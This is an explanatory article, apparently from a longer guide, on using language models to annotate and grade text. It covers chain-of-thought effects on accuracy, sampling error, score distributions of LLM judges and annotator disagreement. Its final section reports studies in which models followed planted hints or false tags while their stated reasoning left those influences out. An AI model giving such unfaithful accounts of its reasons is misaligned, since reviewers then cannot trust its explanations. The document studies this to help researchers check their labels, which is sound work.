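Every prompt contained the full guidelines. The direct version ended with "Do not include any reasoning or explanation." The other version included an instruction to think step by step and then give the label. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five datasets.

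| Model | Direct | Step by step | Change | Smallest and largest change on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.2 | 62.6 | −1.6 | −4.0 to +1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.3 | 63.6 | −1.7 | −5.5 to +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 67.3 | −1.4 | −4.0 to +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 67.4 | −0.4 | −1.5 to +1.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, including for all four models on both legal datasets. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the models may misread specialised guidelines, in which case more reasoning builds on the misreading. All four models were superseded long ago, but the experiment is still useful because it closely resembles ordinary annotation practice, with real guidelines, expert labels and the standard chain-of-thought phrase.

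It is tempting to read the table as evidence that reasoning harms expert annotation. The numbers are too small for that.

### Sampling error with 200 and 1,000 items

If a model's true accuracy is p and we measure it on n items, the standard error of the result is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.65, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points for 200 items and 1.5 for 1,000. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice as large.

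A comparison of two prompts on the same items is a little more precise. Items that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Only those that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong do. If such items make up a share d of the total, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(d / n)

The significance tests that Tseng and colleagues report between different models imply a disagreement rate, d, of roughly 15% to 20%. Labels from one model under two prompts probably differ a little less often, so 15% is a reasonable guess.

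| Number of items | 95% margin for one accuracy | 95% margin for the difference between two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.6 points | ±5.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±2.4 points |

On a single dataset of 200 items, a change of less than about five points could easily be chance, and nearly every change in the last column of the results table is smaller than that. Over all 1,000 items, the interval for Claude 3 Opus runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 0.8, and the interval for GPT-4o from a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 2.0. All four intervals include zero. The largest loss would be distinguishable from zero only if d were below about 7.5%.

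The same intervals do rule out a large improvement. A true gain of more than two points would be surprising for GPT-4o, as would a gain of more than one point for the other three models. It is therefore fair to conclude that reasoning first brought no worthwhile gain, but harm is only a possibility. The best evidence for harm is that all four averages fell, but the models all labelled the same 1,000 items. If that sample happened to contain many items on which reasoning misleads a model, all four averages would fall together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. The intervals also account only for the choice of items within these five datasets, and results might differ for another kind of document.

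A small test may be unable to distinguish a small, real gain from chance. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports GPT-5's scores on the American law school admission test with and without reasoning. On an official test of 77 questions, reasoning raised the score by 5.2 points. GPT-5 got four questions right that it had missed without reasoning, and missed none that it had got right. If reasoning made no difference, each of those four questions would be equally likely to change in either direction, so all four would change in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance. On 1,037 questions the gain was smaller, at 3.4 points, but the probability of such a result by chance was below 0.001.

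On the larger set, reasoning first helped Claude Opus 4 only on logical reasoning, where it added 3.9 points. It added 0.2 points on reading comprehension, which is closer to what annotators do, but both models already had near-perfect scores there and little room to improve.

The same formula can be used to work out how many items a new comparison needs. If d is 15%, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference requires about 470 items, and detecting a two-point difference requires about 2,900. Few annotation projects can spare that many expert labels. If the two prompts look equally good on 200 items, it makes sense to use the cheaper one, but that result doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

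The same limits apply to the second half of the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, which added two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared each with the best non-reasoning model on each dataset, once with the direct prompt and once with the step-by-step prompt. Only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant. In both, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the best step-by-step result, by 6 points on financial relations and by 7 on COVID-19 abstracts. Its leads of 5 and 5.5 points over the best direct results on those datasets were not significant.

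The test was hard on the reasoning models because it compared them with the best of four competitors on each dataset, chosen using the same items, which favors competitors that got lucky. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72.9%, compared with 70.4% for the best direct results, a lead about as large as the margin of error for 1,000 items. Reasoning models may well have a small advantage here that the tests on single datasets were too weak to detect. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found that, when the prompt contained written guidelines, reasoning models did better on every dataset it used. In both comparisons, the models differ in more than their reasoning, so better training may explain the results.

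### Scoring students' work against a rubric

A reasoning model's effort setting lets researchers vary the amount of reasoning without changing the rest of the model. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) varied this setting while scoring 900 conversations from Khan Academy, an online education provider. In each conversation, a high school student answered a mathematics question and then explained the answer to an AI assistant. Three trained people judged whether the student had met each of the two or three criteria in a rubric, and their majority verdicts gave 2,100 reference labels.

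Each table cell shows Cohen's kappa with those labels, followed by the estimated cost of 1,000 model calls. Each call scores one criterion.

| Model | No or minimal reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 ($0.27) | 0.700 ($0.36) | 0.743 ($0.43) | 0.742 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 ($0.95) | 0.705 ($1.15) | 0.752 ($1.47) | 0.763 ($1.85) |
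| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 ($3.22) | 0.760 ($3.95) | 0.759 ($4.79) | 0.763 ($6.12) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 ($0.67) | 0.710 ($0.65) | 0.782 ($2.81) | 0.771 ($1.91) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not available | 0.794 ($3.88) | 0.788 ($4.11) | 0.793 ($4.13) |

Low reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's kappa from 0.701 to 0.760, and more effort added almost nothing. The same setting lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa from 0.756 to 0.705, which recovered only at medium effort. Nano's kappa dipped in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa stayed near 0.79 throughout, and its reasoning grew only from 100 tokens per call at low effort to 124 at high.

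Pooling all five models, Frohn found a statistically significant upward trend with effort, but no single step between effort levels was significant after correction for multiple tests. The pooled analysis doesn't test GPT-5.4's rise or Mini's dip separately. If chance agreement is around 50%, a change of 0.05 in kappa corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, or about 50 of the 2,100 labels. Changes of that size are more believable here than in a sample of 200, but the dips still need to be replicated before they can support a theory.

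The name of an effort level is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. In the sample of calls Frohn used to estimate costs, Gemini 3 Flash wrote no reasoning on the low setting, which may be why its kappa there is almost the same as with minimal reasoning. On the medium setting it wrote 716 tokens per call, and its kappa rose by 0.07. On the high setting it wrote only 417, so high effort was cheaper than medium.

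For a school that wants accurate scores, the choice of model matters at least as much as the reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 at low effort reaches a kappa of 0.760 for $3.95 per 1,000 calls, while GPT-5.4 Nano with no reasoning reaches 0.750 for $0.27. The most accurate configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, costs slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same effort.

Earlier research on grading doesn't show whether these results are typical. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement between models and human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in weighted kappa. They had planned to record whether each study used prompt engineering, but gave up because the studies described their prompts too poorly.

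Other experiments measure how much scores vary, which doesn't directly show whether they are accurate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had GPT-5 compare two business plans 120 times with low reasoning and 120 times with high. High reasoning produced higher scores that were also more spread out. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), by contrast, LLM judges became less consistent when the prompt told them to give a verdict without a rationale.

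### Direct answers that contain reasoning

All these comparisons depend on whether the model reasons when asked to answer directly, and many of them did nothing to prevent it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons between prompting strategies and direct answers. In 16 of them, the researchers had asked for an answer, or simply posed the question, and set no limit on the length of the response.

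Ariel and colleagues call this a requested baseline. In their alternative, a forced baseline, the researcher writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after 16 more tokens, which leaves room for an answer but hardly any for reasoning.

In one example, the researchers told a Qwen model to give only the final answer to a question about dividing 10 by 2/3. The model still wrote 84 tokens, beginning with the rule for dividing by a fraction. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, the model finished in 12 tokens and got the question wrong.

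They ran both baselines and a step-by-step prompt on 29 open-weight models. When asked for only the answer, the average model wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in each of two mathematics benchmarks and on 32% of those in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Some of these long answers only restated the question. Another model labelled whether each long answer contained a genuine reasoning step, and two people checked a sample of its labels. It found such a step in 63% and 68% of the long answers on the two mathematics benchmarks and in 44% of those on BIG-Bench Hard. An even firmer prompt, which forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", still produced long answers a third of the time.

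This reasoning makes the direct answers more accurate, so chain of thought has less left to improve. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the long "direct" answers were correct 38.0% of the time, much closer to the 46.9% for step-by-step answers than to the 17.7% for forced answers on the same questions.

The clearest case is Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, which they ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. The model had given long answers to 79% of the questions when asked only for the answer. If long answers score like chain of thought and short ones like forced answers, then

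requested gain ≈ (1 − w) × forced gain

where w is the share of long answers. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. A reader who saw only the 2.7 would conclude that the best model hardly needs to reason, when in fact it was reasoning already.

The gap was smaller on other benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen4-Max gained 8.0 points over the requested baseline and 16.2 over the forced one. On grade-school mathematics, it gained 1.4 and 6.1. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many answers there are long names, so length no longer indicates reasoning. The forced baseline is also flawed, because beginning a model's reply and cutting it short can change the answer in ways unrelated to reasoning.

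These are all reasoning benchmarks, so applying their results to annotation is an inference. The problem could arise in annotation too. Tseng and colleagues relied on an instruction not to reason, and Guo and colleagues asked for exactly one label. Frohn's models wrote 40 to 51 tokens per score even with reasoning off or at its minimum, far more than a yes or no requires, although some of that may be formatting.

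If the formula holds for labels, spontaneous reasoning makes both gains and losses look smaller than they are, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. Suppose Claude 3 Opus had reasoned in 40% of its direct answers in the expert annotation experiment. Its measured loss of 1.6 points would then correspond to a loss of 1.6 / 0.6 ≈ 2.7 points against answers with no reasoning. The upper end of its interval would rise from a gain of 0.8 points to 1.3, so the conclusion that reasoning first brings no worthwhile gain would still hold fairly well.

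The correction is probably smaller for simple labels. Ariel and colleagues found that models gave long answers more often to harder questions, and deciding whether a film review is positive takes less reasoning than matching a clause to one of 32 legal definitions or judging a proof. The large measured benefits of reasoning on tasks that require checking may therefore be underestimates, while the small effects on topic and sentiment labels are probably about right.

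Adding labelled examples to an annotation prompt may also stop a model from reasoning without the researcher knowing it. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions, with answers but no working, before a grade-school mathematics problem, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples seemed to lower accuracy by 5.7 points when measured with the requested baseline, but raised it by 2.9 points when measured with the forced baseline. The examples had led the models to answer briefly, and the loss of reasoning outweighed their benefit.

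It is easy to check how often the model wrote more than a label by counting the tokens in its direct answers. A strict output limit, like the five tokens that Yue and Vance allowed Haiku, leaves almost no room for reasoning. Someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt already in use should compare it with that prompt as it stands, including any reasoning the model adds unprompted. Testing whether reasoning itself improves the labels requires answers that contain none, which are becoming harder to get because three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off in their current flagship models.

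## Why reasoning first can make grading worse

Reasoning can make a grade worse even when it contains no mistakes. A chain of thought usually ends by naming an answer, and the model then gives that answer nearly all of its probability, although its probabilities before reasoning might have shown that the decision was close. On subjective tasks, such as labelling emotion or hate speech, reasoning can also repeat the answer that was already most probable, or hide disagreement between people.

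### How one line of reasoning removes the spread

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 has a probability for each score before it picks one. These probabilities are its score distribution. Suppose a judge that doesn't reason has these distributions for two answers.

| | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Likeliest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4 | 4.1 |

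The most likely score is 4 for both, so a user who looks only at that score sees a tie. The mean, which G-Eval uses as its score, is a full point higher for B.

If the judge instead reasons first, it might write that A covers the main points despite a slip and deserves a 4, and that B is accurate but could go further and also deserves a 4. Each piece of reasoning may be sensible on its own, but once "4" is in the text, the probability of a 4 is close to 1 for both answers. Both means are then about 4.0, so averaging can no longer separate the answers.

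The lost information still exists, but it has moved. If s is the score and r is the line of reasoning, the variance of the score splits into two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | r)] + Var(E[s | r])

The first part is the variance left in the score after the judge has written a particular r. The second is the variance that comes from the reasoning differing between runs. Answer A's scores have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 × 2² = 0.99. Suppose that reasoning leaves the overall probabilities unchanged, but each r leads to only one score. Then the first part is zero and the whole 0.99 is variance between runs, which someone who runs the judge once can't see.

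*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found this collapse in real judges. The standard deviation of the score distribution fell when the judge reasoned first, and grading often got worse. When judges scored answers separately and the researchers compared the mean scores, judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when it skipped reasoning.

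The 40 cases overlap in their models and test items, so they are weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments. The comparison also favors direct scoring, because its mean covers every score the model gave some probability, while the mean after reasoning depends on a single run. Averaging over many runs of reasoning would have been fairer, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this, and they used only one prompt. The loss of spread also matters only to people who use the mean, not to those who read just the printed score. Those who read the printed score would do well to switch, though, because the mean beat the likeliest score in every type of evaluation Wang and colleagues tried.

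The collapse seems to happen late in the reasoning. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight reasoning models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They pasted each model's reasoning into the others and cut it off at ten points. Halfway through, the reasoning text explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy on one of their datasets, and the rest came mostly from which model was answering. The text explained 65% after nine tenths of it and 99.5% at the end. Chen and colleagues attribute the jump to the explicit conclusion that usually ends a chain of thought. They didn't test whether reasoning without that conclusion would leave more of the spread intact.

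Anthropic ran into this problem in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a language model compared two chatbot answers and picked the less harmful one under a written principle. Its probabilities for the two answers were the training targets for a second model. When the first model chose without reasoning first, these probabilities worked much better than plain 0s and 1s, probably because they were fairly well calibrated. When it did reason first, the reasoning usually included its choice, and the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

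To correct this, the researchers raised any probability below 40% to 40% and lowered any above 60% to 60%. Limits of 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the tighter limits helped more. But if nearly every probability starts out close to 0 or 1, nearly every label ends up at exactly 40% or 60%. That stops the second model from learning false certainty, but it doesn't restore the difference between close calls and obvious ones. *Constitutional AI* mentions that sampling several chains of thought for each label could have recovered that difference.

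### Judges that need their reasoning

Some judges do worse without reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that small models needed to reason when they compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Prometheus-2, an open-weight model trained specifically to judge, scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Losing the benefit of reasoning would not by itself explain a score well below chance, so the model may have been unable to judge properly in a format so unlike its training.

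Reasoning first is also less risky when a judge compares pairs of answers. A judge that scores answers separately often gives two of them the same whole number, and then only the fractions in the mean can break the tie. A judge that sees both answers at once only has to pick the right one, and reasoning can help it do that. The small Qwen 3 judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested on pairs did better with reasoning.

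Stronger models seem to depend less on writing an explanation. On the harder comparisons in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Qwen3-30B's judgments became 52% less stable without a written explanation, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed stable or improved slightly. These figures measure how consistent a judge is with itself, not how accurate it is.

### Getting the spread back

For judgments that need little working out, the easiest remedy is to ask for a score without reasoning and take the mean of the model's probability distribution over the possible scores. This requires a provider that reveals those probabilities and a model that actually answers without reasoning.

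When the judge does have to work something out, the user can run it several times and average the scores. In the worked example, suppose that 55% of the runs on answer A end in a 4 and 45% in a 2, and that B's runs divide 90 to 10 between 4 and 5. No run puts A above 4 or B below 4, so after n runs on each answer their averages tie only if every run gives a 4. The probability of that is

(0.55 × 0.90)ⁿ = 0.495ⁿ

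The judge ties them about half the time with one run per answer, 12% of the time with three runs, and 3% of the time with five. Otherwise, B correctly comes out ahead. Real answers are rarely this far apart, so they will need more runs. The user also has to set the temperature above zero so that the reasoning can vary. At zero, the model picks the most likely token at each step, so all the runs would be nearly identical.

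Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed this idea for judges that compare two answers and may declare a tie. They too found that the verdict is almost certain once a judge has written its reasoning, so they ignore the probabilities within a run and count verdicts across runs. A majority vote would treat 5 votes to 4 like 9 to 0. They instead measure the margin as

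½ · log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

This gives 0.09 for a 5–4 vote and 1.15 for a 9–0 vote. They fit a small statistical model to a set of human verdicts. The model converts the margin and the number of ties into probabilities for "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". Their rule picks an answer only when its probability of being better exceeds one half, and otherwise usually declares a tie. On translations and chatbot answers, this method matched human verdicts better than a majority vote did.

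The fitting step matters because raw vote counts depend on details of the prompt. With three slightly different wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a tie in 12%, 21% and 38% of its verdicts on the same translations. A high number of ties may therefore reflect only the prompt's wording, not how similar the translations are in quality.

Reasoning already takes the most computation, and repeated runs multiply it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, for people with access to a model's internal activations. A simple linear classifier uses these activations to estimate how likely the judge is to be right. Its estimates were better calibrated than those of the alternatives, including repeated runs, and took about a tenth of the computation.

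### Expectations that the prompt doesn't shift

Averaging a judge's runs works when they disagree, but it can't correct an expectation they all share, such as the model's own idea of what counts as anger or disloyalty. The codebook and labelled examples in a prompt are supposed to replace that idea with the researcher's.

Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested whether models label text better when the examples in the prompt include reasoning written by experts. They used six models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini). Each model labelled 100 texts for seven groups of emotions and 100 for six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority. Compared with ordinary labelled examples, the examples with reasoning produced a large gain only for the smallest model on emotions,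 and no improvement on morality.

To find out why, they scrambled the prompt by pairing each example text with labels and reasoning from other, randomly chosen examples. The prompt no longer showed how to do the task, so a model that had been learning from the examples should have labelled the new texts quite differently. The less capable models did. But even with the correct examples, the larger models gave labels closer to the ones they gave under the scrambled prompt than to the human labels.

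That comparison is slightly unfair to the models. People often disagree about emotions, which limits how closely any model can match the human labels, while two runs of one model have the same biases. The difference between the larger and smaller models is better evidence, because both were compared with the same noisy labels.

Reading the reasoning would probably not have exposed the problem. Two experts judged 99% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning about morality relevant and plausible, and 81% when the prompt was scrambled. For emotions, the figures were 95% and 89%. The models regularly missed sarcasm, but what they wrote about the literal meaning made sense.

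This experiment shows that reasoning failed to help, not that it made the labels worse. But the same habit could explain why Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy on safety and factual knowledge. If the prompt doesn't contain the policy or the fact, a longer chain of thought can only draw on what the model learned in training, and may increase the model's confidence in it.

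In the closest recent test, by Chen and colleagues, reasoning pasted in from another model almost completely determined how accurate the final choice was, so text in the prompt can clearly override a model's expectations. This seems to contradict the older result, but in ordinary use a model writes its own reasoning, and its expectations can shape that text from the first sentence. Even with pasted reasoning, the answering model's expectations still affected the probabilities beyond its final choice. On the same dataset, the identity of the answering model explained 83% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched those of human annotators, while the reasoning text explained only 9%.

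The remedy is to have people label the project's own data, then train a model on those labels or at least check one against them. Researchers can also easily run the scrambling test on their own prompts. If shuffling the labels and reasoning in the prompt hardly changes the output, the model isn't learning the codebook from the examples.

### Early commitment in value judgements

Sometimes the correct label is "it could go either way", and a chain of thought that works towards a verdict may miss it. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about 345 serious dilemmas, with each dilemma considered from the point of view of several imaginary characters. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" when asked whether a given character would find an action acceptable. The correct answer is "ambiguous" if the character holds two conflicting values equally strongly, and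 "yes" or "no" if the character sees both sides but gives priority to one.

The table shows accuracy in percent for three older models that don't reason by default and newer reasoning models from the same developers.

| Models | Values equally strong | One value has priority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 38.4 → 24.1 | 92.7 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B → Qwen3-32B | 38.3 → 36.8 | 91.7 → 94.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.3 → 51.0 | 93.9 → 95.2 |

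The reasoning models did better when there was a definite answer. When there was no definite answer, GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, with DeepSeek 3.1 at 12.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet was the exception. The prompt told every model to write its reasoning before the answer, so the table compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The paired models also differ in age and training.

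Lee and colleagues found more "early commitment" in reasoning that led to wrong answers, where the model favours one side before weighing both, and more "overcommitment", where it then keeps arguing for that side. This partly restates the result, since a model that answers "no" to an evenly balanced dilemma must have committed to a side at some point. But it is useful to know that the model often did so near the beginning.

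In other cases the model gave a firm answer after balanced reasoning. One dilemma is about whether to debit a customer's account without consent, when refusing would mean that a woman named Carole loses her job. Qwen3-32B wrote that the character might refuse or might see the debit as a necessary evil, then answered "No". A reader could tell from the reasoning, but not from the label, that the case was close. Claude 4 Sonnet's wording matched its answers better, with hedged reasoning before "ambiguous" and firm reasoning before "yes" or "no".

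Sampling several lines of reasoning might help here, because different runs could commit to different sides, and their disagreement would reveal the ambivalence. Lee and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

### Items on which people disagree

Suppose three of five people call a post hateful and two don't. The majority label is "hateful", and a model that is completely certain of it is scored as fully accurate, even though 40% of the people disagreed. If those who disagreed come mostly from one community, or if the codebook allows both readings, the researcher has lost useful information about the disagreement.

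In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate what share of human annotators would give a label. Their five datasets covered detecting hate speech, recognising emotions and choosing the more helpful chatbot answer. They compared ordinary chat models answering directly, the same models with a chain-of-thought prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models built on the same base models. They tested each at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without examples in the prompt, and with two ways of obtaining the estimate, for a total of 60 set-ups.

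They paid special attention to contested items, on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The table shows how many percentage points the estimated share was off on these items, averaged over the five sizes, with no examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Chat model, direct | Chat model, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helpfulness | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
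| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Chain of thought made the chat models more accurate on every dataset. The reasoning models were always less accurate than the chat models with chain of thought, though in this table they beat direct answers on four of the five datasets. When the prompt included examples, the reasoning models had the largest error on four datasets. Across all matched comparisons on contested items, the reasoning model was closer to the human share only 18% of the time.

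Ni and colleagues trace the difference to training. Developers train chat models partly on human preferences, which vary from person to person. They train reasoning models like R1 largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and the model is rewarded only for getting it right. This training doesn't reward a model for estimating that people would split 60 to 40.

They also read the output for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different estimates. In 85% of these, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's considered how people from different backgrounds might react. Both models had received the same instruction to consider disagreement. Consistent with this explanation, the reasoning models beat the chat models more often than not when the task was to predict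 the single most likely human label instead of a share. Longer reasoning rarely helped them significantly.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Four of the five reasoning models were smaller ones that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's writing, so only the largest had received the rewards directly. The contested items also favor models that tend to give middling estimates, whether or not those estimates reflect insight. The true share on all of these items lies between one third and two thirds, so a model that always answered "half" would be off by at most 16.7 points and would beat every average in the table.

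But on randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the human share in 62% of comparisons. They were also about as good as chat models with chain of thought at telling which items people would disagree on. Their main fault may be giving estimates that are too extreme when people are divided, rather than failing to recognise such items.

Chen and colleagues' results also count against the simple claim that trained reasoning destroys information about disagreement. They used items labeled by 100 people each and compared each reasoning model's distribution with the human one, both when the model answered immediately and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the two distributions closer in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, it did so for four models whose accuracy fell.

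Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, while Chen and colleagues compared a reasoning model with the same model prevented from reasoning, a condition its training hadn't prepared it for. A reasoning model could therefore need its reasoning and still estimate disagreement less well than a chat model. Chen and colleagues also worked mainly from the raw scores behind the model's probabilities, which may make the distributions look less peaked than they are.

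The reasoning may contain information about disagreement that the label leaves out. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models rated how likely a conclusion was. Gemini 3 tended to write longer reasoning for items where the human ratings were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.50.

### Asking for the split and keeping the labels

Asking a model directly how much people disagree gives better estimates than running it repeatedly and counting its labels. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods, and on contested items the direct question gave closer estimates in 98% of comparisons. If each of ten runs gives the most likely human label, all ten may give the majority's label, even when the majority is small. Repeated runs measure the model's uncertainty about its own answer, which can be low even when people are divided, because the model may be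 confident about which side is larger.

Averaging is still useful when each run estimates the full distribution of human labels. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B predict this distribution ten times for each item in four datasets. They then compared averaging the ten predictions with keeping the one whose reasoning scored best when Qwen3-32B itself graded the steps. The table shows the distance from the human distribution, where lower is better. Distances are comparable only within a row because the scales differ.

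| Dataset | One prediction | Average of ten | Best-graded reasoning | Closest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrases | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Averaging reduced the distance by 8% to 9% on every dataset. Choosing by the quality of the reasoning barely reduced it, although the same method worked well on math problems. The last column, which requires knowing the human labels in advance, shows that the ten predictions usually included much better ones. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that the grader couldn't find them because the reasoning was too vague. A prompt that told the model to consider different perspectives helped only a little.

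Human labels remain the most direct source of information about annotator disagreement. Ni and colleagues trained a small language model on the share of annotators who chose each label. On randomly chosen hate speech items, it was better than any of the LLMs at identifying where annotators disagreed (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.46 for the best LLM). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise train LLM judges to reproduce the distribution of human ratings instead of a single score.

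Such training can take thousands of items with several labels each, which many projects can't afford. A few hundred items would be enough to check whether a model's estimates are roughly right, as long as the project keeps each person's label. The majority vote alone doesn't show whether people split three to two or all agreed.

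## Whether the stated reasoning is what produced the label

The reasons a model gives for a label often leave out something that changed the label. In experiments with LLM judges, false tags such as "written recently" reversed many verdicts, yet most of the judges hardly ever mentioned the tags in their explanations. Those judges gave the verdict before the explanation, so the results apply most directly to rationales written after the label. Reasoning written before an answer does influence it, but can still omit other things that influenced the answer.

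### Faithful, plausible and correct

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the label, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The label is correct if it matches the reference label, whether or not the reasoning is faithful or plausible.

The explanation imagined earlier for Haiku's label, that the fence post comment belittles another person, is plausible but unfaithful, because it leaves out the word "you". "The comment addresses somebody as 'you'" is much closer to faithful, but nobody who had read the codebook would accept it as a reason. Haiku's label differs from the crowd's either way, but a reviewer would notice a problem only from the second explanation. On a comment that really is abusive, the first explanation could accompany a correct label and still be unfaithful, if the word "you" had changed Haiku's decision.

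Reading an explanation can show that it is plausible, but not that it is faithful. Unfaithful reasoning may still help predict errors, but a reviewer can't treat it as the model's actual reason for the label.

### Changing the input or changing the reasoning

Researchers have no readable record of the model's true reasons to compare with its explanation, so they change something and see what happens to the label.

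In a cue test, researchers change a detail of the input that shouldn't matter, then check whether the label changes and whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a well-known early version in 2023. They biased prompts towards particular answers, and the models justified those answers in their chains of thought without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in prompts for reasoning models, which often followed the hints but rarely acknowledged them. When Yue and Vance changed "You're" to "They're", they could check only whether the label changed, because Haiku's reasoning was turned off.

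An editing test changes the reasoning and checks whether the label changes too. If the label stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model didn't need the reasoning to produce it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 and found that models' answers sometimes didn't depend on their chain of thought. A 2026 experiment by Chen, Hull and colleagues, which pasted one model's reasoning into another, suggests that newer reasoning models depend on their reasoning a good deal.

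A model can pass an editing test and fail a cue test. To see how, add a tag c to the formula for reason-first prompts, where x is the item, r the reasoning and y the label:

p(y | x, c) = Σ_r p(r | x, c) · p(y | x, c, r)

The tag can affect the label directly, through the second factor. It can also affect the label indirectly, through the first factor, by changing the reasoning the model writes.

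Suppose a judge always writes either "Answer 1 is clearer" or "Answer 2 is clearer" and then gives the matching verdict. It writes that answer 1 is clearer in 72% of runs when answer 1 is tagged "new" and answer 2 "old", and in 42% when the tags are swapped. If a researcher edits the sentence, the verdict always changes to match, so the judge passes the editing test and its reasoning does produce the label. But swapping the tags still changes the verdict in a net 30% of runs, and a reader couldn't learn that from the reasoning.

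Cue tests have a different weakness because they cover only the details a researcher thought to change. Failing one is good evidence that an explanation is incomplete. But a judge that ignores false dates might still favour long answers, so passing shows only that the tested detail wasn't a problem.

### False tags on answers

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the cue test most relevant to LLM judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. Six judges picked the better text in each pair and briefly explained why.

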